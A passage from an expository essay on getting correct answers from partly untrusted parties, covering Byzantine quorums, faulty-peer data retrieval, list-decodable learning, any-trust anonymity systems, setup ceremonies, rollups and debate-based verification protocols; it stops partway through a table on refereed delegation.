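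A plain vote would fail even with nine servers, because the two faulty ones could repeat the old value, which would then beat the new one by four votes to three. Malkhi and Reiter show that a reader who takes the most frequent reply and breaks ties by timestamp needs at least $5f$ servers, or ten in this case.

For *self-verifying* data, such as a value and timestamp that the writer has digitally signed, $3f+1$ servers are enough, or seven for $f=2$. The writer and the reader each wait for five replies. In the worst case, the reader gets replies from two correct servers with the old value, two faulty servers, and only one correct server with the new value. That one reply is enough because the reader discards anything with an invalid signature and takes the latest timestamp among the rest, and the faulty servers can't sign a later value. Without signatures, the reader would need three up-to-date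 replies to outnumber the two faulty servers, so needing only one saves two servers.

If at most two of seven servers are faulty, at least five are correct. The reader still has to hear from a correct server that knows the current value, partly because a signature shows that the writer produced a value but not whether the writer has since replaced it. Malkhi and Reiter give the example of a public database of signed records that say which encryption key belongs to whom. If someone steals a key, the issuing authority revokes its record, but a faulty server can ignore the revocation and keep sending the old record, whose signature is still valid.

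The other reason is availability. If only one server is correct, its reply may be slow to arrive, and a reader that can't tell a slow server from a dead one may stop waiting after hearing only from faulty servers.

Martin, Alvisi and Dahlin later saved another $f$ servers in both cases in *Small Byzantine Quorum Systems*. Their writer sends the new value to the servers without waiting for acknowledgements, since a reliable network will deliver it to every correct server. They count a write as complete only once the correct servers have it, so a reader no longer has to allow for two correct servers that missed a completed write. With $f=2$, ordinary data then takes seven servers and signed data five. But the writer can't detect when a write is complete, and the method doesn't work on networks that lose messages.

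If the network also guarantees a maximum delay, a reader can wait that long and know that it has heard from every correct server. Martin and colleagues give the numbers for this case as well:

| Network and protocol | Ordinary data | Ordinary, $f=2$ | Signed data | Signed, $f=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on delay, writer waits (Malkhi and Reiter) | $4f+1$ | 9 | $3f+1$ | 7 |
| No limit on delay, writer doesn't wait (Martin and colleagues) | $3f+1$ | 7 | $2f+1$ | 5 |
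| Known maximum delay | $2f+1$ | 5 | $f+1$ | 3 |

In each row, signatures reduce the number of servers needed by exactly $f$. With a known maximum delay, ordinary data needs a bare majority of correct servers, as in the argument about the four advisors. Signed data needs only one correct server, as in the protocol for NP problems. However, a single faulty server can then slow down every read by staying silent until the timeout. Martin and colleagues therefore expect some designers to use extra servers even when the network guarantees a maximum delay.

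### A trusted source that anyone can query

A signature lets a reader check where a value came from. Augustine, Biju and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine Resilient Distributed Computing on External Data*, study a stronger check, in which everyone can look up the truth but each lookup costs money. In their *data-retrieval model*, $k$ computers, or peers, must all learn the same $n$ bits of data. A trusted source answers every query about the bits correctly. Messages between peers are cheap, but a fraction $\beta$ of the peers may be faulty and send false information. The model comes from blockchain oracles, which are networks of computers that fetch outside facts, such as stock prices, for programs on a blockchain.

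If the peers could learn the data only from each other, they could not tolerate half or more of them being faulty. With the source, any honest peer can look up all $n$ bits alone, so the problem has a solution for every $\beta$ below 1. The remaining problem is to share the lookups so that each peer makes fewer, without accepting false bits from faulty peers.

A peer can check a claim by querying the source. Checking a claim about a single bit, such as "bit 17 is 1", takes one lookup, the same as finding the bit without help, so verification is no easier than generation. Verification becomes easier when peers make longer claims. Suppose a peer receives several different versions of a 1,000-bit segment, one of which is guaranteed to be correct. It finds a position where two versions differ, looks up that bit, and discards every version that has it wrong, repeating this until one version remains.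 Each lookup removes at least one version, so four versions take at most three lookups, whereas reading the whole segment would take 1,000.

*Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Byzantine Majority Settings* (Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses this trick in a two-round protocol. In the first round, each peer picks a segment at random, looks up all of it, and sends the result to everyone else. If enough peers are honest, several of them will almost certainly pick each segment. In the second round, each peer ignores versions of a segment that too few others reported, and uses lookups to choose among the rest. Many liars must report the same false version for it to be considered, which limits how many false versions they can add.

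Their slower protocol for the same problem uses close to the fewest possible queries to the source for any fixed $\beta$ below 1. It goes through the bits one at a time and lets a peer rely on others' reports when only one of the two values has enough support. If both do, the peer queries the source and permanently ignores everyone who reported the wrong value, so liars who force an extra query can't do so again.

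If the honest peers cannot trust the others, they must make at least $n$ lookups in total. With a million bits and 100 honest peers out of 1,000, each honest peer must make 10,000 lookups on average, compared with a million for a peer working alone. With high probability, the protocol stays within a logarithmic factor of this average.

These results assume that messages arrive on time. Without that assumption, peers again need an honest majority to be sure of avoiding most of the lookups. *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Asynchronous Faulty Settings* (Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that if half or more of the peers may be faulty and there is no limit on delays, any protocol sometimes makes a peer look up more than half of the data. In that setting, a protocol that makes no random choices does no better than having each peer look up everything.

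Their proof again compares two worlds, one where every bit is 0 and one where the adversary places a single 1 where a certain honest peer is unlikely to look. Messages from the other honest peers are slow, so this peer hears only from faulty ones, who behave in both worlds as if every bit were 0. The peer can't tell the worlds apart unless it looks up the bit that differs. If fewer than half of the peers are faulty, $f+1$ matching reports are enough to settle a bit without a lookup, for the same reason as in Malkhi and Reiter's storage system.

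### Narrowing the field to a short list

Sometimes the asker can check only a little. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study data in which only a fraction $\alpha$ of the points are genuine. If half the points are genuine and the other half are a copy of them shifted far away, nobody can tell which half is genuine. But the asker can report two estimates and be confident that one of them is about right.

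Suppose 900 sensors measure the temperature of a room. Of these, 300 work and give similar readings, while the other 600 may report anything. If 300 readings are close to 18 degrees, 300 to 21 and 300 to 24, any of the three groups could be the working sensors. A fourth group of that size is impossible, so a list of three temperatures is enough. Unreliable sensors with scattered readings don't form a large enough group, and those with readings close to the correct ones can shift the estimate only slightly. Charikar and colleagues extend this idea to much harder problems with many dimensions. They call a problem *list-decodable* if an efficient algorithm can produce a short list that is guaranteed to contain an accurate answer.

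One reading from a thermometer that the asker trusts would settle the temperature. In Charikar and colleagues' *semi-verified* model, the asker has a large untrusted data set and a few points known to be genuine. The researchers estimate that the number of verified points needed to choose among $m$ candidates is proportional to $\log m$. To see why, suppose the right candidate fits every verified point and each wrong one has at most an even chance of fitting any given point. After $k$ independent points, the expected number of wrong candidates left is at most $m/2^k$. For 1,000 candidates, 17 points bring this below 0.01.

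The conversion also works in reverse. If $k$ verified points are enough to solve a problem, the asker can draw random groups of $k$ untrusted points and solve the problem with each group. Each group is entirely genuine with probability about $\alpha^k$, so roughly $(1/\alpha)^k$ groups should include one that gives the right answer. If a tenth of the data is genuine ($\alpha = 0.1$) and $k=3$, the list has about 1,000 candidate answers.

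A short list is less useful when only one advisor is honest. If one of $n$ advisors is honest, then $\alpha = 1/n$ and the list may have $n$ entries, one for each advisor. For a yes-or-no question, the list is just "yes" and "no", so the asker learns nothing from it. The method saves work when the honest minority is large enough to form a recognisable group and the question has many possible answers.

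Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who wants the best items from a large collection and hires people to rate them. Only a fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable. If $\alpha$ is less than half, the dishonest raters can copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings but shuffle which items get which scores. The manager then can't tell from the ratings alone which group is honest, and has to rate some items personally.

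Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a group containing a fraction $\alpha$ of everyone. If $\alpha$ is 20%, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. Each person rates so few items that two raters seldom have one in common, so the algorithm has to find the groups from the pattern of all the ratings together. The manager rates a few random items and picks the group whose judgments match best. With 99% probability, the items selected this way are on average almost as good as the best ones. The number of items the manager must rate depends on the desired accuracy but doesn't grow with the size of the collection. In the bound Steinhardt and colleagues prove, halving $\alpha$ requires eight times as many ratings from each rater but hardly any more from the manager.

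The early algorithms produced short lists with rough answers, and no amount of verified data can make the best entry on a list more accurate than it is. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can be as accurate as the asker likes. They estimate the centre of a normally distributed cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, and for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ they need a list of length

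$$L = \exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right).$$

They also prove that no method can do much better. The list's length doesn't depend on $d$, but it grows very fast as the error shrinks. If a tenth of the points are genuine, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the hidden constant is 1, the list has about $10^{230}$ entries, so at this accuracy the result only shows what is possible in principle. Choosing from the list takes far fewer verified points, on the order of $\log L/\varepsilon^2$, or about 53,000 under the same assumptions. Verified points alone would also be enough, but the number needed would grow in proportion to $d$, so the untrusted data helps only when $d$ is large.

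### Scoring every contribution

An asker with some trusted data can also use it to score each contribution without first looking for groups. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) does this for machine learning spread across many computers, called workers. In each step, every worker proposes an update to the model, and a central server combines the proposals. Zeno needs only one worker that isn't faulty, whereas most earlier methods for coping with faulty workers needed an honest majority because they looked for updates that resemble one another.

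For a model with parameters $x$, the server gives a proposed update $u$ the score

$$f_r(x) - f_r(x-\gamma u) - \rho\lVert u\rVert^2,$$

where $f_r$ is the model's error on a few examples that the server has drawn itself, $\gamma$ is the size of the step, and $\rho$ sets a penalty for large updates. An update scores well if it reduces the error without changing the model too much. The server draws the examples after the proposals arrive, so faulty workers can't tailor their updates to them. It then discards at least as many of the lowest-scoring updates as there may be faulty workers, and averages the rest. If 19 of 20 workers may be faulty, it keeps only the update with the highest score, which scores at least as well as the honest worker's.

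Xie and colleagues tested this by training an image classifier with 20 workers. Zeno did better than the methods they compared it with when most workers were faulty. One of those methods, Krum, chooses the update closest to its neighbours and can tolerate at most eight faulty workers out of 20. In the tests with mislabelled training data, each worker computed its update from 100 images, and the server scored each update on only four.

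## Is the "any-trust" assumption in systems design the same argument?

Engineers who design privacy tools and blockchains often assume that at least one server in a group is honest, without knowing which one. They call this *any-trust*, or a one-of-N assumption. The multi-oracle model relies on a similar-sounding promise, but there the asker collects replies, checks each one and needs a single valid certificate (a *certificate pool*, for short). In the system that gave any-trust its name, the honest server keeps a secret instead of sending a certificate.

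### Where the word comes from

The word "anytrust" appeared in April 2012 in *Scalable Anonymous Group Communication in the Anytrust Model*, by Wolinsky, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues. The paper describes a way to send messages to a group without revealing who wrote them, intended for people like the bloggers of the Arab Spring, whose governments could watch all their internet traffic. The users' computers, or clients, send their messages through a small set of servers, ideally run by independent organisations. The researchers would have preferred clients to trust no server at all, but each client has to trust that one of the servers is honest. The name comes from *anycast*, a way to send a message to any one of several recipients without caring which.

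Under one definition of any-trust, an honest server follows the protocol and does not save, leak or share anything it should hide or destroy. This server has to keep information secret, whereas an honest advisor in a certificate pool only has to give its answer.

Wolinsky and colleagues compare their model with Tor, an anonymity tool that usually passes a user's traffic through three relays. In Tor, the first and last relays can expose the user if they collude. In an any-trust system with ten servers, all ten would have to collude.

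### How one secret hides a sender

The method behind this is the *dining cryptographers network*, or DC-net, which David Chaum invented in the 1980s. Early versions worked only for a few dozen people. In 2012, Wolinsky, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues reported in *Dissent in Numbers* that their system, Dissent, could handle more than 5,000 clients.

Suppose Alice wants to send the single bit 1, and Bob has nothing to send. Each shares a separate secret coin toss, 0 or 1, with each of three servers. Everyone publishes one bit, which is 1 if their coins contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Alice flips her bit before publishing it, because her message is 1.

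| | Coin with Server 1 | Coin with Server 2 | Coin with Server 3 | Message | Published bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | none | 0 |
| Server's published bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |

The five published bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. They contain an odd number of 1s, so the message is 1. This works because each coin affects two published bits, one from a client and one from a server, so it cancels out.

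Suppose Servers 1 and 2 collude to find out who sent the message. They remove their own coins from the clients' published bits, which leaves 0 for Alice and 1 for Bob. They can infer from Server 3's published bit that its two coins are equal. If both coins are 1, Alice sent the message. If both are 0, Bob did. The coins were fair, so the two cases are equally likely, and the colluding servers have learned nothing about who sent it. Alice stays anonymous because the servers can't distinguish the two cases, which is the same problem that defeated the asker who had four advisors and no certificates.

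Server 3 alone is enough because it shares a coin with every client. Wolinsky and colleagues show that an honest client is hidden among all the honest clients exactly when at least one server is honest. (There must also be other honest clients. If Bob is a spy, he knows that he didn't send the message, so Alice must have.)

One honest advisor is enough in a certificate pool because the asker can recognise a right answer among wrong ones. Alice, by contrast, can't tell from anything she receives which server is honest. If Server 3 secretly gave the other two a copy of its coins, all five published bits would stay the same. She is safe only because the colluding servers cannot cancel coins they don't know.

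The two arguments also fail differently. If every advisor in a certificate pool lies, a sound checker still rejects every certificate for a false statement, but if all the servers in Dissent collude, Alice loses her anonymity without warning. Dissent also relies on computations being hard, because its computers generate long strings of coins from shared keys that an attacker must not be able to work out.

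### One server can stop everything

Each message is masked with coins from every server, so the group can read it only if every server takes part. If a server goes offline, Dissent halts until that server returns or an administrator forms a new group without it. A dishonest server can therefore stop the system by not responding, or spoil a round by publishing wrong bits. But malicious servers cannot unmask clients unless all the servers collude, as Feigenbaum and Ford (2013) explain in *Seeking Anonymity in an Internet Panopticon*.

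Continuing without a missing server would be dangerous, since it might be the only honest one. Corrigan-Gibbs, Wolinsky and Ford (2012), in *Proactively Accountable Anonymous Messaging in Verdict*, outline a remedy they had not yet built. If at least $h$ of $M$ servers are honest, the servers can split their secret keys in advance so that any $M-h+1$ of them can reconstruct a missing server's key. With ten servers, three of them honest, any eight can reconstruct a missing key, so two may go offline. The seven dishonest servers can't reconstruct an honest server's key because they are one short of eight.

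In general, this system needs $f+1$ honest servers to survive the loss of $f$, and Wolinsky and colleagues expected Dissent to need the same. A certificate pool doesn't have this requirement, because silent advisors can't block a valid certificate.

### Where checking comes in

A secret protects Alice only if the other servers handle her message properly. Before each session, Dissent uses a *shuffle* to assign each client a time slot without revealing which client has which slot. As Feigenbaum and Ford describe it, each client wraps a message in several layers of encryption, one for each server. The first server removes its layer from every message, shuffles the messages and passes them on, and the other servers do the same. If one server keeps its shuffle secret, nobody can match the final messages to the clients who sent them.

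But suppose the first server adds a second copy of Alice's message. The honest server shuffles both copies, and the one message that appears twice at the end must be Alice's. To prevent this, each server can prove that its output is a reordering of its input without revealing the order. Alternatively, each client can confirm that its own message came through once and unaltered before anyone removes the last layer of encryption.

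DC-nets have a similar problem with jamming, because a single client can spoil a round by sending random bits. Dissent could trace the culprit afterwards, but this was slow, and a group of infiltrators could keep the channel blocked by letting one member get caught at a time. In Verdict, everyone must prove in advance that their message is well formed.

Verdict replaces the coins with algebra. Each server $j$ has a private number $b_j$ and publishes $B_j = g^{b_j}$, where $g$ belongs to a group in which recovering $b_j$ from $B_j$ is thought to be infeasible. Client $i$ chooses a random $r_i$ and sends

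$$R_i = g^{r_i}, \qquad C_i = m_i\,(B_1B_2\cdots B_M)^{r_i}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the message if the current slot belongs to client $i$, and 1 otherwise. Server $j$ then sends $S_j = (R_1R_2\cdots R_N)^{-b_j}$. The product of all the $C_i$ and $S_j$ is the message, because each factor $g^{r_ib_j}$ in a client's contribution cancels with its inverse in a server's.

To jam the round, a client without the slot would have to send some other value of $C_i$. Each client therefore proves that either $C_i$ has the form above with $m_i = 1$, or the client knows the slot owner's private key. The proof doesn't reveal which, so the real sender stays hidden. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues require these proofs to be complete and, except with negligible probability, sound. They also tested a hybrid that uses ordinary coins until somebody jams the channel, then switches to proofs. In a group of 1,000, it cut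 the time to find a culprit from 20 minutes to 26 seconds.

These proofs are certificates, but they show only that a message has the right form. A server can pass every check and still give $b_j$ to the other servers.

### Secrets that nobody should know

Setup ceremonies combine secrecy and checking in a similar way. Some cryptographic schemes need a public list of values

$$g^{\tau},\; g^{\tau^2},\; g^{\tau^3},\;\ldots$$

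computed from a secret number $\tau$. Anyone who learns $\tau$ can forge proofs in the scheme, so nobody should know it. In a ceremony, the participants update the list one after another. Each picks a random number $r$, raises the first value to the power $r$, the second to $r^2$ and so on, and then destroys $r$. This replaces $\tau$ with $r\tau$, so the final secret is the product of everybody's numbers.

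The arithmetic is modulo a prime. Suppose the prime is 11 and the colluding participants know that their numbers multiply to 5. If one honest participant chose $r$ at random from 1 to 10, the secret $5r$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, so what the others know doesn't help them narrow it down. Real ceremonies use a prime far too large for anyone to try every possibility.

A participant could ruin this by choosing $r=0$, which would make the secret 0, or by throwing the list away and starting a new one from their own secret. According to the *KZG10 Ceremony audit report*, which examined Ethereum's ceremony, the coordinator checks that no value is zero, that the values are successive powers, and that the new list was derived from the old one. If an update fails these checks, the coordinator discards it and gives the previous list to the next participant. A bad participant therefore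 can't erase an honest one's number or stop the ceremony.

The first major ceremony of this kind was for the cryptocurrency Zcash in 2016. It had only six participants because it needed many rounds of communication, and everyone who used Zcash was effectively trusting that at least one of the six was honest (*How do trusted setups work?*, 2022). Ethereum's KZG ceremony, named after the scheme that needed the list, ran for 208 days in 2023 and received 141,416 contributions, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2024). The number of people is unknown but smaller, since many contributions came from linked addresses with a single owner. These extra identities would be a serious problem in a vote, but they do no harm here because multiplying by another number cannot reveal an honest participant's number.

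They don't make the result much safer either, because contributions can fail together. If each contribution independently had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being honest, the chance that all 141,416 were dishonest would be about 1 in $10^{61}$. But if everyone had used the same web page, and there was a 1% chance that it leaked their numbers, the ceremony would have had at least a 1% chance of failing. The organisers therefore wanted contributions to be varied as well as numerous. Contributors could use different software, and 14 special contributions drew their random numbers from sources such as a marble machine, a satellite and exploding chemicals.

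A participant who destroyed their own number and can see their contribution in the public record doesn't need to trust anyone else. Other people have to believe that at least one contributor managed, in the Ethereum Foundation's wording, to "successfully conceal their secret", because the record proves that every update was valid but can't prove that anyone destroyed their number.

Most users never check the record themselves. According to Baghery (2025), in *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau*, the designers of an earlier protocol calculated that checking one update could take 55 minutes for a large application. They left the job to the coordinator and anyone else who wanted to do it. Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues (2022), in *Powers-of-Tau to the People*, designed ceremonies that people can join without a coordinator's permission and whose checks run on Ethereum. A user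 who relies on volunteers has to assume that at least one of them checked and would have reported any problem.

### Claims that stand unless someone objects

Optimistic rollups make this reliance on an alarm a formal rule. A *rollup* processes transactions outside a blockchain such as Ethereum and posts the results there, which is cheaper than having every computer on the blockchain repeat the work. An *optimistic* rollup posts its results without proof, but anyone can rerun the transactions and object to a wrong result, usually within a week. The blockchain then settles the dispute by narrowing it to one step and checking that step itself. If nobody objects in time, the result becomes final.

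The idea is older than rollups. At Devcon 0, a 2014 meeting of Ethereum developers, Vlad Zamfir and Vitalik Buterin discussed how a blockchain could use the product of two very large matrices without every computer calculating it. In the transcript published by Early Days of Ethereum, Buterin says people would trust the result by default, but anyone could challenge it for a certain period.

This closely resembles the coNP protocol of Feige and colleagues, with the blockchain as the asker and a proven error as the counterexample. The argument is therefore the same as in a certificate pool, but the asker relies on the half of it that assumes an honest advisor. Nobody has to prove that a result is right, so a false one stands if every watcher is dishonest or inactive.

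In an optimistic rollup, silence therefore means that a result is accepted, and accepting a false one can give one user's money to another. In the timetable example, silence means that nobody found a timetable, and an asker who wrongly concludes that none exists misses a solution. Even a small chance that nobody is watching a rollup matters more than the earlier formula for silence suggests, because the formula assumed that an honest advisor was equally likely to be present whether the statement was true or false. A thief can wait to post a false result until the watchers are likely to be away.

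*Trust-efficient design*, a design essay from Arbitrum, which develops rollups for Ethereum, says that an honest party must also be competent and diligent. Someone who would report a theft but hasn't rerun this week's transactions doesn't count as honest in this sense.

The judge has to be reliable too. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* lists two assumptions behind optimistic rollups: at least one validator is honest, and the underlying blockchain works, although attackers may be able to keep messages off it for up to a week. Blockchains themselves generally need an honest majority. One honest validator is enough for the rollup only because a much larger, mostly honest group decides the disputes.

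A *ZK rollup* comes closer to a certificate pool, because it posts a short proof with every result and the blockchain checks the proof before accepting the result. If no one posts a proof, the blockchain accepts no new result. But the checker is a large piece of software, and *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025) warns that a flaw in it could let an attacker steal all the users' assets.

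### What "one of N" leaves out

In *Proof of Stake*, a collection of essays, Buterin sorts systems by how many participants must behave as expected, and out of how many. A conventional company is "1 of 1" because everything depends on one party. A blockchain is "N/2 of N" because it needs a majority. In a "0 of N" system, users check everything themselves. A "few of N" system needs a small fixed number of reliable participants, and an "N of N" system, which he calls dystopian, needs everyone to behave. In a "1 of N" system, one participant behaving as expected is enough, and he puts setup ceremonies and systems that let people prove fraud in this category.

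Buterin considers "1 of N" closer to "0 of N" than to "1 of 1", because a user whose provider disappears or turns malicious can switch to another. Switching works for certificate pools, but less well for systems that rely on secrets. Alice can change servers if hers drops her messages, but not if the servers are secretly pooling their coins, because she has no way to notice. And if a secret number from a ceremony leaks, no one can make it secret again.

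He also asks how a system fails when its assumption is wrong. In a *liveness failure*, users temporarily can't do something, such as withdraw their money. In a *safety failure*, something happens that the system was supposed to prevent. By this test, Dissent belongs in two of his categories, "1 of N" for anonymity and "N of N" for staying online.

| System | What the one honest party supplies | What silence means | Can one dishonest party halt it? | If nobody is honest |
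|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate pool | A certificate | Nobody found an answer | No | False statements still fail the check, but the asker may miss a true one |
| Dissent and Verdict | A secret that the others can't cancel | A silent server blocks the round | Yes, any server can | The servers can find out who sent each message |
| KZG ceremony | A secret number and a valid update | The coordinator moves on to the next participant | No participant can, but the coordinator can | The participants can pool their numbers and forge proofs |
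| Optimistic rollup | An objection to any false result | The result becomes final | A watcher can only cause delay, but a sole operator can stall it for a time | False results become final |

### Why Arbitrum's AnyTrust needs two

Arbitrum calls a cheaper version of its rollup AnyTrust, but that version assumes at least two parties are honest. Watchers can rerun transactions only if they have the data, and an ordinary rollup pays to store all of it on Ethereum. In Arbitrum's *AnyTrust Protocol*, a committee of $N$ members stores the data instead. Each member signs a promise to supply it on request until a certain date. Once enough members have signed, the rollup posts the signatures to Ethereum in place of the data.

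If at least $H$ members are honest, the number of signatures required is

$$K = N + 1 - H.$$

At most $H-1$ signatures are then missing, so at least one honest member must have signed. Arbitrum's *DAC/DAS Operations Guide* gives the example of a committee of eight with two members assumed honest, which needs seven signatures and can therefore work with one member absent. If only one member were assumed honest, all eight would have to sign, and any member could block the process by refusing. Verdict's proposed remedy for missing servers requires the same number, $M-h+1$, for the same reason. Operators can choose another value of $H$, but it is usually two.

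The signatures prove that seven members made a promise, but not that they will keep it. According to Arbitrum, if too few members are honest and the committee withholds the data, the chain halts instead of accepting a wrong result. Members who only refuse to sign do less damage. By default, the rollup gives each member five seconds to respond. If it can't collect enough signatures, it posts the full data to Ethereum for a while, which costs more but keeps the chain running.

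*Trust-efficient design* suggests also letting such a committee confirm results immediately if enough members agree, so that users don't have to wait a week. The essay argues that this adds no risk, because a malicious committee could already do fatal harm by abusing its control of the data. But if the documentation is right that withholding data can only halt the chain, the power to confirm results is more dangerous than control of the data, because a malicious committee could use it to approve a theft before an honest watcher has time to object.

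## Can one honest advisor suffice when there is no short certificate?

Some true statements have no known certificate short enough for an asker to read. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) asked whether you can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy $a^2+b^2=c^2$, as 3, 4 and 5 do. A valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and a list of the colours, which takes up less than a kilobyte, proves it. No valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The search that proved this took about two days on a cluster with 800 processor cores, and the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild the proof, but the asker would still have to check the full version.

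*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes another check of the same result, using a program that had itself been formally proved correct. Keeping this program simple meant giving it a more detailed proof, which came to 389 terabytes. Repeating the search took 508 days of processor time, adding the detail took 871, and checking took 2,608, about five times as long as the search. The result still depends on the logical formula being a correct translation of the question about triples. In 2017 Heule settled a similar problem about sums, known as Schur Number Five, with a proof of about two petabytes, ten times the size of the original proof about triples.

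Only the "no" answer is hard to certify in these cases, but in many games neither answer has a known short certificate. Suppose White and Black play a board game that always ends after a limited number of moves, and the asker wants to know who wins if both play perfectly. To prove that White wins, an advisor would have to give White's reply to everything Black might do. If Black has ten choices on each of 20 turns, the proof must cover $10^{20}$ sequences of moves, and a proof that Black wins would be just as long. For some of these games, when the board can be any size, finding the winner is among the hardest problems in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time.

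### Playing the game out

Feige and colleagues found that an asker with two advisors, one of them honest, doesn't need to see the whole strategy. The asker shows both advisors the starting position and asks who wins. If they agree, the answer is right. If they disagree, the asker makes them play each other, each taking the side they said would win. The asker passes on each move, checks that it is legal and updates the board. An advisor who fails to send a legal move loses at once. The asker believes whoever wins the game.

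The honest advisor always beats the liar, because it named the side with a winning strategy and has enough computing power to follow that strategy.

For example, take a game with 21 counters. The players take turns to remove one, two or three, and whoever takes the last counter wins. White goes first. The honest advisor says that White wins, and the liar says that Black does. The honest advisor takes one counter, which leaves 20. However many the liar takes, the honest advisor then takes enough to make four between them, leaving 16, 12, 8, 4 and finally none. The asker follows 11 moves, while White's full strategy covers $3^5 = 243$ ways for Black to play. The asker doesn't need to know the trick with multiples of four. (That trick is a short proof for this particular game. The protocol is useful for games where nobody knows such a trick.)

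The record of a game is much weaker evidence than a certificate, since White may have won only because Black blundered, and two liars can stage any result they like. The asker can rely on the result only because one of the players is honest. A third person who doubts that either player is honest learns nothing from the record.

Adi Shamir, one of the three researchers, proved in 1990 that an asker can do without this promise. Building on work by others, he showed that a single untrusted advisor can prove any true answer to a PSPACE problem if the asker chooses some questions at random. A liar then has only a tiny chance of getting a false answer accepted. The asker has to turn the problem into algebra and make random choices, whereas an asker who watches a game only has to know the rules.

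With more than two advisors, the asker picks any two who gave different answers, lets them play, and drops the loser. The honest advisor never loses, so after at most $n-1$ games everyone left gives the honest advisor's answer. In a game between two liars, the one who gave the right answer may lose on purpose, but the winner must still agree with the honest advisor or play against it.

Anonymous replies make this harder, because a liar can pretend to support the right side and then send bad moves for it. The asker can keep every move, but then the number of games multiplies with each turn, and discarding some moves could mean losing the honest advisor's. Feige and colleagues solve this with a table of positions that has at most $n$ rows and $n$ columns, with the same side to move in every position. An advisor who wants to continue picks one column and makes a legal move in each of its positions.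 The resulting positions form one row of the next table, so $n$ advisors never produce more than $n$ rows.

Suppose it is White's turn and White can win every position in some column. The honest advisor picks that column and plays the winning moves. The next table then has a row, say the third, in which White is winning everywhere. Now it is Black's turn. Every column crosses the third row, so whichever column an advisor picks, the third position in the reply is still a win for White. White is therefore winning throughout the third column of the following table, whatever the liars put in the rest of it.

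### Who sees whose messages

Feige and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time asker on such an anonymous network also can't settle any question outside PSPACE if the liars see the honest advisor's message in each round before they send their own. This holds even with only one liar and secret coin tosses.

The proof describes an algorithm that simulates the asker using only a polynomial amount of memory. The algorithm treats all possible conversations as a tree. It chooses the messages of the advisor arguing for "yes" to make a final "yes" as likely as possible, and those of the advisor arguing for "no" to make it as unlikely as possible. The right answer is "yes" if the resulting probability of a final "yes" is more than one half. The tree is enormous, but the algorithm explores one path at a time and stores only that path.

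The order of the messages matters. If the honest advisor always saw the liar's message first, each could send a single bit, and the asker could answer "yes" if the bits differ and "no" if they match. The honest advisor would choose the bit that gives the right answer. This would work for any question, however hard, without the asker having to check anything.

Neither situation applies when the asker has a private line to each advisor, because no advisor knows what the others have sent. In 1988 nobody knew whether such an asker could solve problems beyond PSPACE. Feige and Joe Kilian settled this in 1997. According to *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014), they showed that one round of private questions is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE, and a polynomial number of rounds is enough for exactly those in *EXP*, the class of problems that a program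 can solve in exponential time.

One problem in EXP is deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an $n$-by-$n$ board with no limit on the length of the game. Such a game can last exponentially many moves, so the asker couldn't wait for the advisors to play it out, but private questioning can still find the winner. EXP has also been proved to contain problems outside P, but nobody has proved that NP does.

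The asker doesn't have to follow a whole debate, either. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter who is too busy to hear more than a few sound bites from two candidates. The candidates take turns writing their arguments on a public record. The voter reads a few randomly chosen bits of it, the same number however long the debate is. With the right format, this is enough to decide every problem in PSPACE.

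The format makes both candidates write in an error-correcting code, in which the encoded versions of any two different messages differ in a large share of their bits. A small change to an argument therefore changes much of the encoded text, so a few samples are likely to reveal it. At the end, the candidate arguing for "yes" adds a proof that a voter who had read everything would have agreed, or that the other candidate broke the code's rules. The voter can check this proof by sampling too. When the candidate with the right answer debates well, the voter is never wrong if that answer is "yes", and is wrong at most half the time after one reading if it is "no". Ten independent readings bring that risk below one in a thousand.

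*AI safety via debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, has the same structure with a human judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and challenge each other's claims until they reach a point that the person can judge. Unlike a board game, where the rules determine who has won, a debate depends on the person judging that last point correctly.

### Finding one wrong step in a trillion

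In these theorems, the honest advisor has unlimited computing power. Real advisors don't, but many askers only want someone to run a program that would take too long on their own computer. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) presents a protocol for this situation, called *refereed delegation*. The asker sends the same program and input to several servers and gets the correct output if at least one server is honest.

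A program's *state* is everything in its memory and registers, and each step of the program changes it. The asker supplies the starting state, so two servers that disagree about the output still agree about the state at the start. There must then be a step where they agree about the state before it and disagree about the state after it. The program makes no random choices, so at most one of them is right about that step.

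The asker finds the step by repeatedly halving the stretch of the computation in dispute. Suppose the program takes $2^{40}$ steps, or about 1.1 trillion, and the liar's version is wrong from step 700 billion onward. The asker first asks both servers for their state halfway through. They agree, so the dispute must be about the second half. The search continues like this:

| Round | Asker requests the state after step | Replies | Steps still in dispute |
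|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 549,755,813,888 | Same | 549,755,813,888 |
| 2 | 824,633,720,832 | Different | 274,877,906,944 |
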